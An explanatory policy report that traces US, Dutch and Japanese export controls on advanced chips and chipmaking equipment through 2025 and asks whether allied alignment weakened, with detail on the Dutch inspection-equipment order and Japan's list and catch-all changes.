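# Did Allied Alignment on China Chip Controls Weaken During 2025?

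## The controls at the start of 2025 and how a weakening would show

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they ship certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips, especially those that train and run artificial intelligence. The controls cover both finished chips and the machines used to make them, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME).

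American firms make only some of those machines. The five largest toolmakers are ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, so the policy works only to the extent that the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate. "Allied alignment" means how closely the export controls of US allies match those of the United States in items, buyers, services and enforcement. At the start of 2025 the match was partial. The Dutch and Japanese controls served the same purpose as the American ones but were looser in several respects, and most of those differences were already two years old.

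### Why one country's ban fails

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine prints each pattern with light, and other machines deposit thin films, etch away unwanted material, implant ions, clean the wafer and measure the result. ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of EUV machines, which print the most advanced chip patterns. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. ASML also sells immersion DUV machines, the previous generation, which can still make advanced chips if the factory prints a layer in several passes. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produces its 7-nanometre chips that way. Among American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Lam Research are strongest in deposition and etching, and KLA is strongest in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron competes with the Americans in deposition and etching and leads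 in the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it.

Washington has no American product to withhold in advanced lithography. It does in etching and deposition, but if it bans only American firms from selling to China, a Japanese competitor takes the order. The Chinese factory still gets its machine, and the American firm loses the revenue. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that her task was to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023), a New York Times article from January 2023, reported that Dutch and Japanese officials also feared foreign competitors would take whatever business their own firms gave up in China. According to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026), some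 policymakers and executives in Tokyo thought that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that relied on Chinese customers.

### From October 2022 to December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted advanced chips and some of the equipment for making them. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support the production of certain chips in China, even where no American product was involved.

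The United States imposed its chip controls before its allies had agreed to anything. The magazine The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for an account published in September 2025. It describes slow talks with the Netherlands and Japan while Nvidia prepared full production of its H100 chip, which officials did not want Chinese buyers to get. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called going alone a "down payment" that would show the allies America had "skin in the game". The rules applied to some foreign-made chips but not, as Swanson noted at the time, to foreign-made chipmaking machines, so a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could carry on much as before.

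The talks then sped up. In January 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House in Washington, and on 27 January the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in barring some shipments. None of the three governments published the terms. An expert quoted by Swanson said the three countries' restrictions could take months or years to match, which proved about right.

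Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, and the Dutch added more up to January 2025. Chinese factories bought more equipment before the 2023 controls took effect. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan. Washington added more equipment to its own list in October 2023. The Wire China reports that the three governments then argued over which companies to cut off, which tools to restrict and whether their nationals could service machines in China; the American rules were stricter on each point.

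### The rule of 2 December 2024

In its last weeks, the Biden administration tightened the controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of equipment, three types of software and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The bureau also added 140 organisations, mostly Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

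*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two tiers of equipment controls. Machines useful only for advanced chips fall under a country-wide control, which restricts sales to any buyer in China. For a much longer list of machines, used for both old and new chips, BIS relies mainly on entity-based controls, which restrict sales to named companies or factories, and on rules about what the buyer will make. Sixteen organisations, nine of them new to the Entity List, received a Footnote 5 designation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). This designation extends the controls on the longer list to foreign-made machines.

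That reach rests on the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends US export law to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or containing products made with it. Without the rule, the law covers only goods that leave the United States and foreign goods with enough American content, in most cases 25 percent of their value. When the first Trump administration blacklisted the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019, this coverage proved too narrow, because suppliers replied that their goods had never passed through the United States. In 2020 the administration used the FDPR to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips, on the ground that TSMC made them with American machines.

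The 2024 rule extends this logic from goods made with American tools to goods that contain a part made with American tools. If an etching machine built in South Korea for a factory in China belongs to one of the listed categories, the exporter has to ask whether it contains a chip made with US-derived equipment. BIS presumes that every chip was, so any chip in the machine is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. If the exporter also knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to China, it needs a US licence. The same test applies to the longer equipment list when a Footnote 5 company is a party to the deal. CSIS concluded that the rule could conceivably cover equipment from any company in the world.

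The country-wide licence duty does not cover most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted their home countries. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) exempts exporters in countries named in an annex, and exporters in any country that has "implemented equivalent controls", meaning that it lists the same item and reviews licences by the same policy. The annex, BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), names 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

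A country in the annex does not have to pass a test of equivalence, although summaries of the rule often merge these two routes and imply that the Netherlands and Japan were exempt only while their controls matched. Washington certainly expected them to match, and CSIS describes the exemption as a reward for countries that align themselves. But when BIS explained why the Footnote 5 controls generally spare the 33 countries, it pointed out that their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern", which is a lower bar than having used that authority. An ally that falls behind stays exempt unless BIS removes it from the annex, which BIS did not do in 2025. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), a copy of the regulations last checked for updates on 15 December 2025, still lists both countries.

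The exemption also depends on where the goods ship from. A Dutch or Japanese firm exporting from home follows its own government's controls, but the same firm exporting from a plant in Malaysia falls under the American rule. CSIS saw this as an advantage for the allies, because ASML, which had threatened in early 2024 to move operations out of the Netherlands, could no longer escape controls by doing so.

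The rule immediately widened the gap between the United States' controls and those of its two main partners. American firms now faced tighter limits on selling general-purpose tools to the marked Chinese companies, while Dutch and Japanese firms shipping from home did not, unless their own governments acted. BIS seems to have foreseen this, since its default policy is to judge licences for exports to Footnote 5 companies case by case where an uncontrolled foreign machine does the same job. Officials also told CSIS that the new limits on tools for multi-pass printing would have the most impact once allies adopted them too.

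According to an unconfirmed report in the trade publication DigiTimes, Japan also pressed Washington, arguing forcefully against putting CXMT, China's strongest maker of DRAM memory chips, on the Entity List. CXMT stayed off the list. If the report is right, American and Japanese policy matched at the end of 2024 partly because Washington asked for less.

### What Dutch and Japanese law allows

Could the allies have matched the American rules if they had wanted to? Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study from March 2025, went through the statutes to find out. They sort export controls into four kinds: by item, by end user (who receives the goods), by end use (what the goods are for) and on services. Their findings for the three countries come to this:

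| Kind of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | National list; can single out China and reach foreign-made goods | EU list plus national additions; applies to all destinations | National list, including items outside international agreements; no country officially targeted |
| End user | Entity List | None; only EU sanctions | End User List, for organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
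| End use | Weapons of mass destruction and, since 2022, advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Services | Licence duty on Americans who support advanced chip production in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction |

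Much of the difference comes from history. Most allied systems grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, must all agree before adding an item to the common list. This can take three years even when nobody objects, and the founding document rules out controls aimed at a particular state.

Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the US understanding with the Netherlands and Japan had three gaps. It put no limits on Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped with advanced chip production in China, it included no equivalent of the Entity List, and it did not specifically address China's efforts to build its own chipmaking machines. The third gap matters because a Chinese toolmaker that can buy foreign components can replace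 foreign machines sooner.

Allen and Goldston also note that governments decide licence applications differently. Washington generally presumes it will refuse a licence to sell controlled chips to China, so the licence requirement is effectively a ban. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan did not intend to apply its equipment controls with that presumption. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, described her government's policy as "country-neutral", with officials weighing the product, its use, the end user and the destination in each case.

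No ally has anything like the FDPR either, and Allen and Goldston use an older dispute to show why this matters. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. A World Bank analysis later found that Japanese firms had moved production of those chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the licensing rule.

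Even so, Allen and Goldston argue that missing legal powers alone cannot explain the gaps, and that enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter. Their best evidence is the 2023 controls. The Netherlands based its licence requirement on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade act. Both governments already had the powers they needed, but they acted months after Washington. Allen and Goldston leave open whether the cause was clumsy American diplomacy or a lack of political will in the allied capitals.

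The argument is strongest for items, because both governments have shown that they can add a machine to the list. For services, it depends on how the law is interpreted. BIS based its control on American engineers on a decision that help with advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. The allies also control services connected with such weapons but have declined to interpret the wording so broadly. An ally that adopted the American interpretation might already have the power to impose a similar control, though the interpretation was new even in the United States and a Dutch or Japanese court might not accept it.

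Restrictions on specific end users are the hardest to impose, at least for the Dutch. EU members have no national list of forbidden buyers, and EU sanctions need unanimity among the member states. This matters only for goods outside the control list, because officials can refuse a licence for a listed machine based on who is buying it. Adding items to the control list therefore gives the Dutch government some of the power an entity list would, without publicly naming any buyer.

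### Measuring a change

Judging whether alignment weakened requires measures that can be compared over time. Five cover most of what the three governments have argued about, though outsiders can observe some much more easily than others.

The items controlled are the easiest to follow because governments publish their lists, which show whether more or fewer types of machine need a licence at the end of the year than at the beginning. The buyers covered are nearly as easy to follow in the United States and Japan, which publish names, but much harder in the Netherlands. Servicing means maintenance, repair, spare parts and software support for machines already delivered. It needs a separate measure because a ban on new machines doesn't stop Chinese factories from using the ones they already have, which will run well for as long as the maker services them.

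Looser licensing would be hard to detect. A ministry could start approving applications it used to refuse without changing the regulations, and companies seldom have a reason to publicize the approvals. Stable published rules are therefore not quite proof that the controls stayed as strict.

Actual sales show what reached China, but they can mislead as evidence of alignment. Equipment imports rose in the summer of 2023 because buyers wanted to purchase before the coming controls took effect. Sales can fall because a control works, or because Chinese factories have enough machines or have found domestic ones. A year's figures are therefore evidence about alignment only when the reason for them is known.

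Reports on the subject also tend to blur three different events. One is the withdrawal of a control, which is weakening in the plain sense. A government withdraws a control when it takes a machine off its control list, stops checking sales to a particular buyer, or begins to approve exports it had refused.

Failing to adopt a control that Washington has requested differs from loosening an existing one, because the ally's current rules do not change. The effect on the gap between American and allied controls depends on whether and when Washington has imposed the restriction on its own firms. If American firms have been under it for years, the gap stays the same. If Washington imposes it during the year and the allies do not follow, the gap grows even though no ally has loosened anything, as happened for a time in December 2024. If Washington has not imposed it on American firms, an ally's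 refusal creates no gap.

A public dispute between allies may be an early sign that an export rule will change, but it doesn't itself change the rule, and governments can tighten controls while such a dispute is under way. In January 2025 two vice-presidents of the European Commission publicly objected to a new American rule that limited exports of AI chips, including to parts of the EU. In the same month the Dutch government announced that more types of chipmaking equipment would need an export licence.

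For the same reason, a difference between American and allied rules in 2025 shows only that alignment was incomplete, though such differences are often cited as evidence of a decline. The Netherlands had no entity list in 2025, but it had none in 2023 either, when Wolf complained about it. Japanese engineers were as free to service Chinese machines before the second Trump administration began as they were afterward. To show that alignment weakened, one would need evidence that the gap was wider in December 2025 than in January.

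A control list that nobody updates loses force every year as technology advances and Chinese firms stockpile, set up shell companies and learn to do more with older machines. That is a good reason to want more controls, but it does not show that allied alignment has weakened. American lists lose force this way as well as Dutch ones, and controls can become less effective while the allies remain fully aligned.

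The starting date affects whether an allied measure counts as tightening or as catching up. Exporters had to comply with most of the December 2024 US equipment provisions from 31 December, so the gap between US and allied controls widened in 2024, and a Dutch or Japanese measure that closed part of it in 2025 counts as tightening. With a November 2024 starting date, the same measure would count as catching up. The date of decision also matters, because a control that took effect in spring 2025 may have resulted entirely from talks with the Biden administration and be little evidence of how the allies regarded its successor.

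## The Dutch licence requirement for inspection equipment

The first allied measure of 2025 was a Dutch licence requirement for exporting certain measuring and inspection machines for advanced chips. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced it on 15 January, five days before Donald Trump returned to office, and it took effect on 1 April. The order is broader than the Dutch government suggested when it said the change covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". Its definitions of the inspection machines follow the American rule of December 2024 almost word for word.

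### Which machines need a licence

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps to become chips, and an error at any of them can ruin it, so factories check wafers along the way. Inspection machines look for defects, such as a stray particle or a broken line in the pattern. Electron-beam models show smaller details than optical ones but scan more slowly. Metrology machines measure the pattern, including overlay, which is how accurately one layer lines up with the one below. Overlay is especially important to a factory like SMIC's that prints a layer in several passes, because each pass has to line up with the others.

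The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, contains the legal definitions. An inspection machine needs a licence if it takes patterned wafers at least 300 millimetres across, its maker designed or modified it to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and it uses at least one of four technologies: light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better, a cold field emission source (which gives a very fine electron beam), or more than one electron-beam source. A second entry covers machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometre, if they also fit inside the equipment that coats and develops wafers or can switch wavelengths within 25 milliseconds.

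Van Gerven (2025) pointed out in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* that the most advanced factories now deal with defects below 10 nanometres. The licence requirement, with its 21-nanometre threshold, therefore also covers machines less capable than those factories need.

The order added controls on much more than inspection equipment, which received most of the press coverage. It raised the number of hardware entries on the Dutch list from six to eighteen. Seven of the twelve additions cover machines that deposit thin films, and two cover cleaning machines. Another covers upgrades that raise the hourly output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1 percent, so selling such an upgrade from the Netherlands to a Chinese factory requires a licence even if the factory already owns the machine. The order also added software for designing the masks used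 in DUV lithography.

Few companies export the covered equipment from the Netherlands, and it makes up a small part of their sales, according to the order's explanatory note. ASML sells both optical and electron-beam inspection machines. ASM International, a Dutch company, specialises in deposition, the field that most of the new entries cover. Van Gerven thought the order would not apply to Nearfield Instruments, a smaller Dutch firm, because its machines examine the wafer with a fine mechanical probe, a technique the order does not mention. The American firm KLA was already subject to US rules, and the Dutch order makes it harder for a Chinese factory to replace a KLA machine with one from ASML.

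### A licence for every destination outside the EU

The order uses a procedure the Netherlands set up in 2023. Under Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the exporter applies to Dutch customs and names the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

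The requirement applies to all exports from the Netherlands to destinations outside the European Union, including Taiwan and the United States as well as China. The government decides case by case and said in its announcement that the measure was not an export ban. The order does not single out China, so how strict it is toward Chinese buyers depends entirely on officials' licensing decisions.

The order was the second amendment to the 2023 measure, and a further change followed in November 2025:

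| In force from | Change to the Dutch national list | Licence applications the ministry expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | First list: newer immersion DUV machines, some deposition equipment, protective films for EUV masks | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 7 September 2024 | Older immersion DUV machines | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
| 1 April 2025 | Inspection, overlay measurement, cleaning, more deposition equipment, lithography upgrades, mask software | No figure; a lighter burden than earlier amendments |
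| 15 November 2025 | Five entries moved to the EU's own list | No added burden |

The ministry's estimates support its claim that the January order was narrow. The ministry expected less paperwork from the twelve entries added in 2025 than from the 2024 amendment, which added only one type of lithography machine. This is most likely because Dutch firms export few of the machines listed in 2025.

The 2024 amendment also changed which government licensed exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. These machines align a new pattern with an existing one to an accuracy of between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, compared with 1.5 nanometres or less for the models listed in 2023, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). Since October 2023 Washington had restricted sales of the older models to some advanced Chinese factories,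 on the ground that the machines had American content. The American rule stopped applying, however, once the exporting country put the machine on its own control list. After the Dutch did so, ASML would apply for these licences to The Hague instead of Washington, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described the effect as both retaking oversight and aligning the two countries' policies.

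### What the order matched and what it left out

The January order came six weeks after the American rule. Its entries for defect inspection and overlay measurement use the same thresholds as the Bureau of Industry and Security's, including the 1.65-nanometre beam and the 25 milliseconds. The entries for cleaning machines, lithography upgrades and mask software also have close American counterparts, as do at least two of the deposition entries.

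The Dutch list had no entries for the etching, ion implantation and annealing equipment in the American December rule. American and Japanese firms dominate etching and implantation, so Dutch controls on that equipment would stop few sales. The January order also left out two kinds of measuring equipment on the American list, which may be more important because Dutch firms do sell measuring equipment. The first is stand-alone machines that measure the shape of a wafer before exposure so that the lithography machine can correct for it. The second is optical tools that measure thin films and the dimensions of the three-dimensional transistors in advanced chips.

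Washington controls these inspection machines mainly by buyer and end use. The Dutch rule is formally broader, since it covers any buyer outside the EU, but it names no company and sets no presumption that officials will refuse a licence. The electronics trade publication Evertiq reported that in December 2024 ASML warned investors that the Dutch authorities might reach the same security assessment as Washington about particular Chinese factories, which could affect its exports of immersion DUV machines to those sites. The January order does not list any such sites. If officials began refusing licences for them, they did not announce it.

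Meijer and Sterling reported in *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* that ASML expected the order to have no impact beyond the guidance it had issued in December, when the American rule came out. ASML had said then that any effect in 2025 would fall within its existing outlook, and had raised the possibility that the Dutch would follow Washington. It may therefore have expected no additional impact because it had already allowed for the order, not because the order would have no effect. The company's forecasts are also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can buy, because ASML (2024) based its long-term scenarios on worldwide demand for wafers, whichever country produces them.

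### Alignment or Dutch control

The order can be read as real alignment, since the Netherlands adopted American definitions within weeks for machines that companies could previously export without a licence. A week after the announcement, and two days after Trump's inauguration, Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the two countries "are aligned" on China policy. He also expected Trump to press as hard as Biden had, which gave him a reason to stress agreement.

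The other reading is that The Hague took a small step mainly to keep control of licensing. Klever justified the order by the need to "maintain control over who gains possession of what technology". A ministry spokesperson told Meijer and Sterling, without mentioning Washington, that technical developments would occasionally require minor changes to the rules. Dutch industrial policy shows the same interest in keeping control. In a letter of 27 May 2025, published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the cabinet proposed to concentrate on "control points", essential parts of the chip supply chain in which the Netherlands or Europe leads the world, and gave ASML's know-how as an example.

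The comparison with September 2024 is imperfect, though, because Washington was already licensing the two lithography models then, and the Dutch government could take back that authority. In January 2025 there was no such authority to take back, since the American rule generally exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands. At most, the Dutch order made Washington less likely to withdraw the exemption and claim authority over the inspection machines later.

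Both motives could easily have played a part. Whatever the motive, the order closed part of the gap in controlled items that the December rule had created. The motive matters more for predicting what the Dutch government will accept next. A government that wants to make its own decisions can accept a longer list, because its officials still judge each sale. It has good reason to resist a ban imposed from outside, such as the one proposed in the MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill that the Dutch opposed.

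The ministry prepared the order and consulted the industry while Biden was president. But the order took effect on 1 April, the day before Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, including the EU, and the Dutch government left it in place. Global Trade Alert's *Netherlands* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists it as in force with no revocation date. Leaving a rule in place takes less commitment than adopting one, but the government could have suspended it if it had wanted to retaliate through chip controls.

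### The rest of 2025

In November, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) removed five of the eighteen hardware entries from the Dutch list, including the one for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines. The European Commission had added the same items to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so exporters still needed a licence, now under EU law. Dutch customs converted existing licences automatically. The change slightly extended the controls, because the EU list applies in every member state and included two products that the Netherlands had not controlled before. The ministry knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either of them.

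The other thirteen entries, including inspection equipment and the older lithography models, stayed on the national list. Every hardware entry from January was therefore still controlled in late November, on either the Dutch or the EU list. The same order repealed a separate Dutch measure on other dual-use goods, Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), because all its items had also moved to the EU list. Apart from moving entries to the EU list, the Dutch neither added to nor relaxed their published equipment controls after January.

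Less public information is available about licensing practice. Around the start of 2024, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two newer immersion DUV models. The public learned of this from ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), which said that the decision affected a small number of customers in China.

Official statistics are little help. On 17 January 2025, two days after Klever's announcement, Reuters reported that the government leaves billions of euros of ASML's sales to China out of its regular disclosures on sensitive exports. The ministry said such figures would be easy to trace to particular companies and would reveal commercially sensitive information. The government had told parliament that China was the sixth-largest destination for Dutch dual-use goods in 2023, with €253 million, but Sterling calculated that China would have ranked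 first if the figures had included ASML. ASML publishes its sales to China, but those figures do not show how officials decided its licence applications.

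## Japan's new item controls, and entity lists in Japan and Taiwan

On 31 January 2025, sixteen days after the Dutch announcement, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed adding more chipmaking equipment to its control list. The proposal included machines for etching, ion implantation and annealing, which were in the American rule of December 2024 but not on the Dutch list. Japan took other measures later that year, but only the January items closely follow an American rule.

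| In force from | What changed | Destinations | What an exporter has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | 42 more organisations on the End User List, 748 in all | Organisations in 15 countries and regions | Check the buyer's name; get a licence unless the goods clearly have no weapons use |
| 28 May 2025 | 21 chip, quantum and other items on the control list | All | Get a licence |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider catch-all control for conventional weapons; 835 organisations on the End User List | Varies with the goods; ordinary chips now need checks for China | Check the use and the user; apply for a licence if either raises concern |
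| 14 February 2026 | Equipment containing certain programmable chips on the control list | All | Get a licence |

### The chip and quantum items

METI took comments on the draft until 1 March. The government issued the cabinet order on 28 March, and it took effect on 28 May. The Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), a Japanese body that advises exporters, reviewed each entry in the draft. Its *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025) lists fifteen items connected with advanced chips, four with quantum computers and two others: a type of metal 3D printer and a technology for coating heat-resistant ceramics.

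Ten of the chip items are types of manufacturing or inspection equipment. They include plasma machines for implanting ions, laser equipment for heat treatment, and nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern onto the wafer instead of printing it with light. Another entry covers etching machines for the vertical electrodes that connect stacked chips, as in high-bandwidth memory. The draft also listed a cleaning process, equipment for upgrading lithography machines, and machines that find defects and measure the alignment between chip layers, all of which have counterparts in the Dutch order.

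The remaining chip items include design software, some silicon and germanium materials, and fast processors. A processor needs a licence if it exchanges at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and has a total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed, of at least 6,000. Computers that contain processors that meet these thresholds need a licence too. METI's guidance lists graphics and neural processors as examples, so the processor entry covers chips used for AI. For quantum computing, the draft covered cooling equipment, signal amplifiers and probes that test wafers at very low temperatures.

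According to CISTEC, Japan has controlled quantum computers, cryogenic chips and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips, since September 2024. Some accounts attribute some of these earlier controls to the 2025 order. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto 2026), an article from a company that sells export control software, lists quantum computers and cryogenic chips among the order's subjects. Counting them again would overstate how much Japan expanded its controls in 2025.

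Japan's control list applies to exports to every country, and exporters apply to METI for a licence if their product meets the list's specifications. Hamamoto explains that for the 23 types of equipment Japan listed in 2023, exporters can use bulk licences for 42 countries and regions but need individual licences for about 160 others, including China. He adds that applications to send advanced equipment to China must meet a high standard, though he gives no approval figures. The effect on China therefore depends on how officials decide these applications, as it does in the Netherlands.

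The evidence that Japan was following Washington is strong. CISTEC notes that most of the new equipment entries correspond to entries that BIS added or revised in December 2024. The law firm Baker McKenzie attributes the order to agreements in the international export control regimes. That explains its routine changes, such as a revised entry on catalysts for making heavy water, but not why the new controls on chipmaking equipment match the American ones.

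The order is much harder to read as a response to the second Trump administration. METI published the draft eleven days after Trump took office, so most of the drafting must have happened under Biden. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had not yet met Trump; Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* gave 7 February as the expected date of their meeting.

The general approach was older. In April 2024 an advisory committee to METI recommended that Japan and its partners control sensitive items once technical discussion in the international regimes had matured, without waiting for every member to agree. METI told CISTEC that the additions of September 2024 fitted this recommendation. METI's public reasoning had also changed. In 2023 it presented the first 23 equipment items as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement that took account of other countries'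 controls. In 2024 it said that several countries already had similar measures and that Japanese companies would therefore compete on fair terms. CISTEC interpreted the new wording as a shift from a Japanese measure to a joint one. Matching partner countries' controls was therefore an established practice in Japan by January 2025.

The Japanese government could still have dropped the draft, but it issued the order in March and let it take effect eight weeks after Trump's April tariffs, which also covered Japan. Despite the trade dispute, it completed a control it had already prepared, as the Dutch government did.

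The January package did propose one small relaxation for the chip industry. Exporters would be able to use a bulk licence, with conditions, for some pressure gauges and filter parts used in chipmaking, even for countries outside the international regimes. The committee had recommended this because it considered the risk of diversion low. Exporters would still need a licence for these parts, which were controlled because of their possible use in weapons of mass destruction, not because they help make advanced chips.

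### The End User List and the 42 additions

METI revised its End User List the same day it published the draft, so some press reports treated the two as a single measure against Chinese chip companies. But METI has issued the list since April 2002, long before the chip controls, to help exporters apply the catch-all control, which requires a licence for goods that are not on any control list when their use or user raises concern. METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) says the list now has 748 organisations and "is not an embargo list".

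Anyone exporting goods or technology under the catch-all control has to check whether the user is on the list. If it is, METI's legal notice *「外国ユーザーリスト」について* (2025) requires a licence unless the use, the terms of the deal and other circumstances make clear that the goods will not be used for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that can establish this may ship without asking METI. A listing does not mean that METI has found the organisation guilty of anything.

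The US Entity List is stricter. The US government can list an organisation for activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, even if they don't involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS added sixteen organisations in January 2025, partly over advanced chip production in China. According to Thompson Hine, an American law firm, exporters then needed a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules. They needed one even if they judged a particular shipment harmless.

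The American Entity List also affects companies in Japan. ARC Watching's *米国輸出管理規則改定の日本企業への影響* (2025), a Japanese business bulletin, explains that a Japanese exporter may need an American licence to re-export American goods built into its own product, and that a customer's place on the list may raise a concern under METI's catch-all control. Japanese practice therefore follows American listings somewhat more closely than a comparison of the two countries' lists would suggest, although Japanese law still governs decisions under the catch-all control.

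Japan has a true embargo list, but it is part of the country's sanctions over Ukraine. *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), METI's slides for a trade-control seminar in November 2025, shows that Japan bans exports to 56 organisations outside Russia and Belarus, 31 of them in China. Japan added nine organisations to this group in September 2025. The government is thus willing to cut off Chinese organisations that it connects with Russia's war, but it has not done the same to a company simply for making advanced chips.

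The 42 additions to the End User List came from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan*. Tom's Hardware reported that Japan had blacklisted "42 Chinese companies", but the same article later correctly described them as "42 entities worldwide".

The new revision added about nine mainland Chinese organisations on net, judging by the totals before and after it. After the December 2023 revision, the list had 706 organisations, of which 101 were Chinese, according to Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*. Tom's Hardware put the Chinese total after the new revision at around 110. The net increase could be perhaps a few more or fewer than nine, because the later figure is rounded and may treat Hong Kong differently. Iran had more than twice as many organisations on the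 2023 list as China.

Some of the new Chinese entries may be chipmakers, but the number is not known because METI labels each organisation by the type of weapon that raises concern, such as missiles or nuclear weapons, and not by industry. The figure of 42 therefore does not show how far Japan moved towards the American policy of cutting off particular chip factories.

### The wider catch-all control

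Japan has separate catch-all controls for weapons of mass destruction and for conventional weapons. Until October 2025, the conventional-weapons control had little effect on ordinary trade with China, because a company selling goods not on Japan's export control list needed a licence under it only if METI sent a notice about that export.

The Japanese government issued a reform on 9 April and gave companies six months to prepare. Since 9 October, exporters have had to make their own checks for six groups of goods: machine tools, integrated circuits, aircraft and their parts, radio navigation equipment, other navigation equipment and inspection equipment. An exporter has to apply for a licence if it confirms that the goods will go into conventional weapons, or if the buyer's background suggests that they might. Customs codes define the groups, so the rule can cover cheap, ordinary chips as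 well as advanced ones.

These checks apply to most destinations, including China. Exporters to countries under a UN arms embargo already had to consider how any uncontrolled goods would be used, and they now have to consider who will use them as well. A separate provision covers 27 countries that Japan trusts to run strict controls, including the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea. METI can now require a licence for uncontrolled goods going to one of these countries if it suspects that they will be sent on to somebody else. CISTEC describes this as a first for Japan's catch-all controls.

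The reform extended Japan's chip controls to ordinary products, as Hamamoto argues, but its test still concerns weapons. A Chinese factory does not meet that test merely by producing advanced chips for phones or data centres, whereas the American end-use control of 2022 applies to advanced chip production whatever the chips are for. The reform narrowed the gap with the United States in checks on buyers, but it added no equivalent of the 2022 rule and no separate control on Japanese engineers who service machines in China.

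The reform also had little to do with American chip policy. Both CISTEC and Baker McKenzie trace it to the committee report of April 2024, seven months before the American election. In its slides, METI attributes the reform to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after which Japanese machine tools and electronic components turned up in the production of conventional weapons. A government worried about such goods reaching Russia has good reason to check Chinese buyers, whatever it thinks of Washington's chip controls. The reform did tighten Japan's rules in 2025, but it would probably have happened under any American president.

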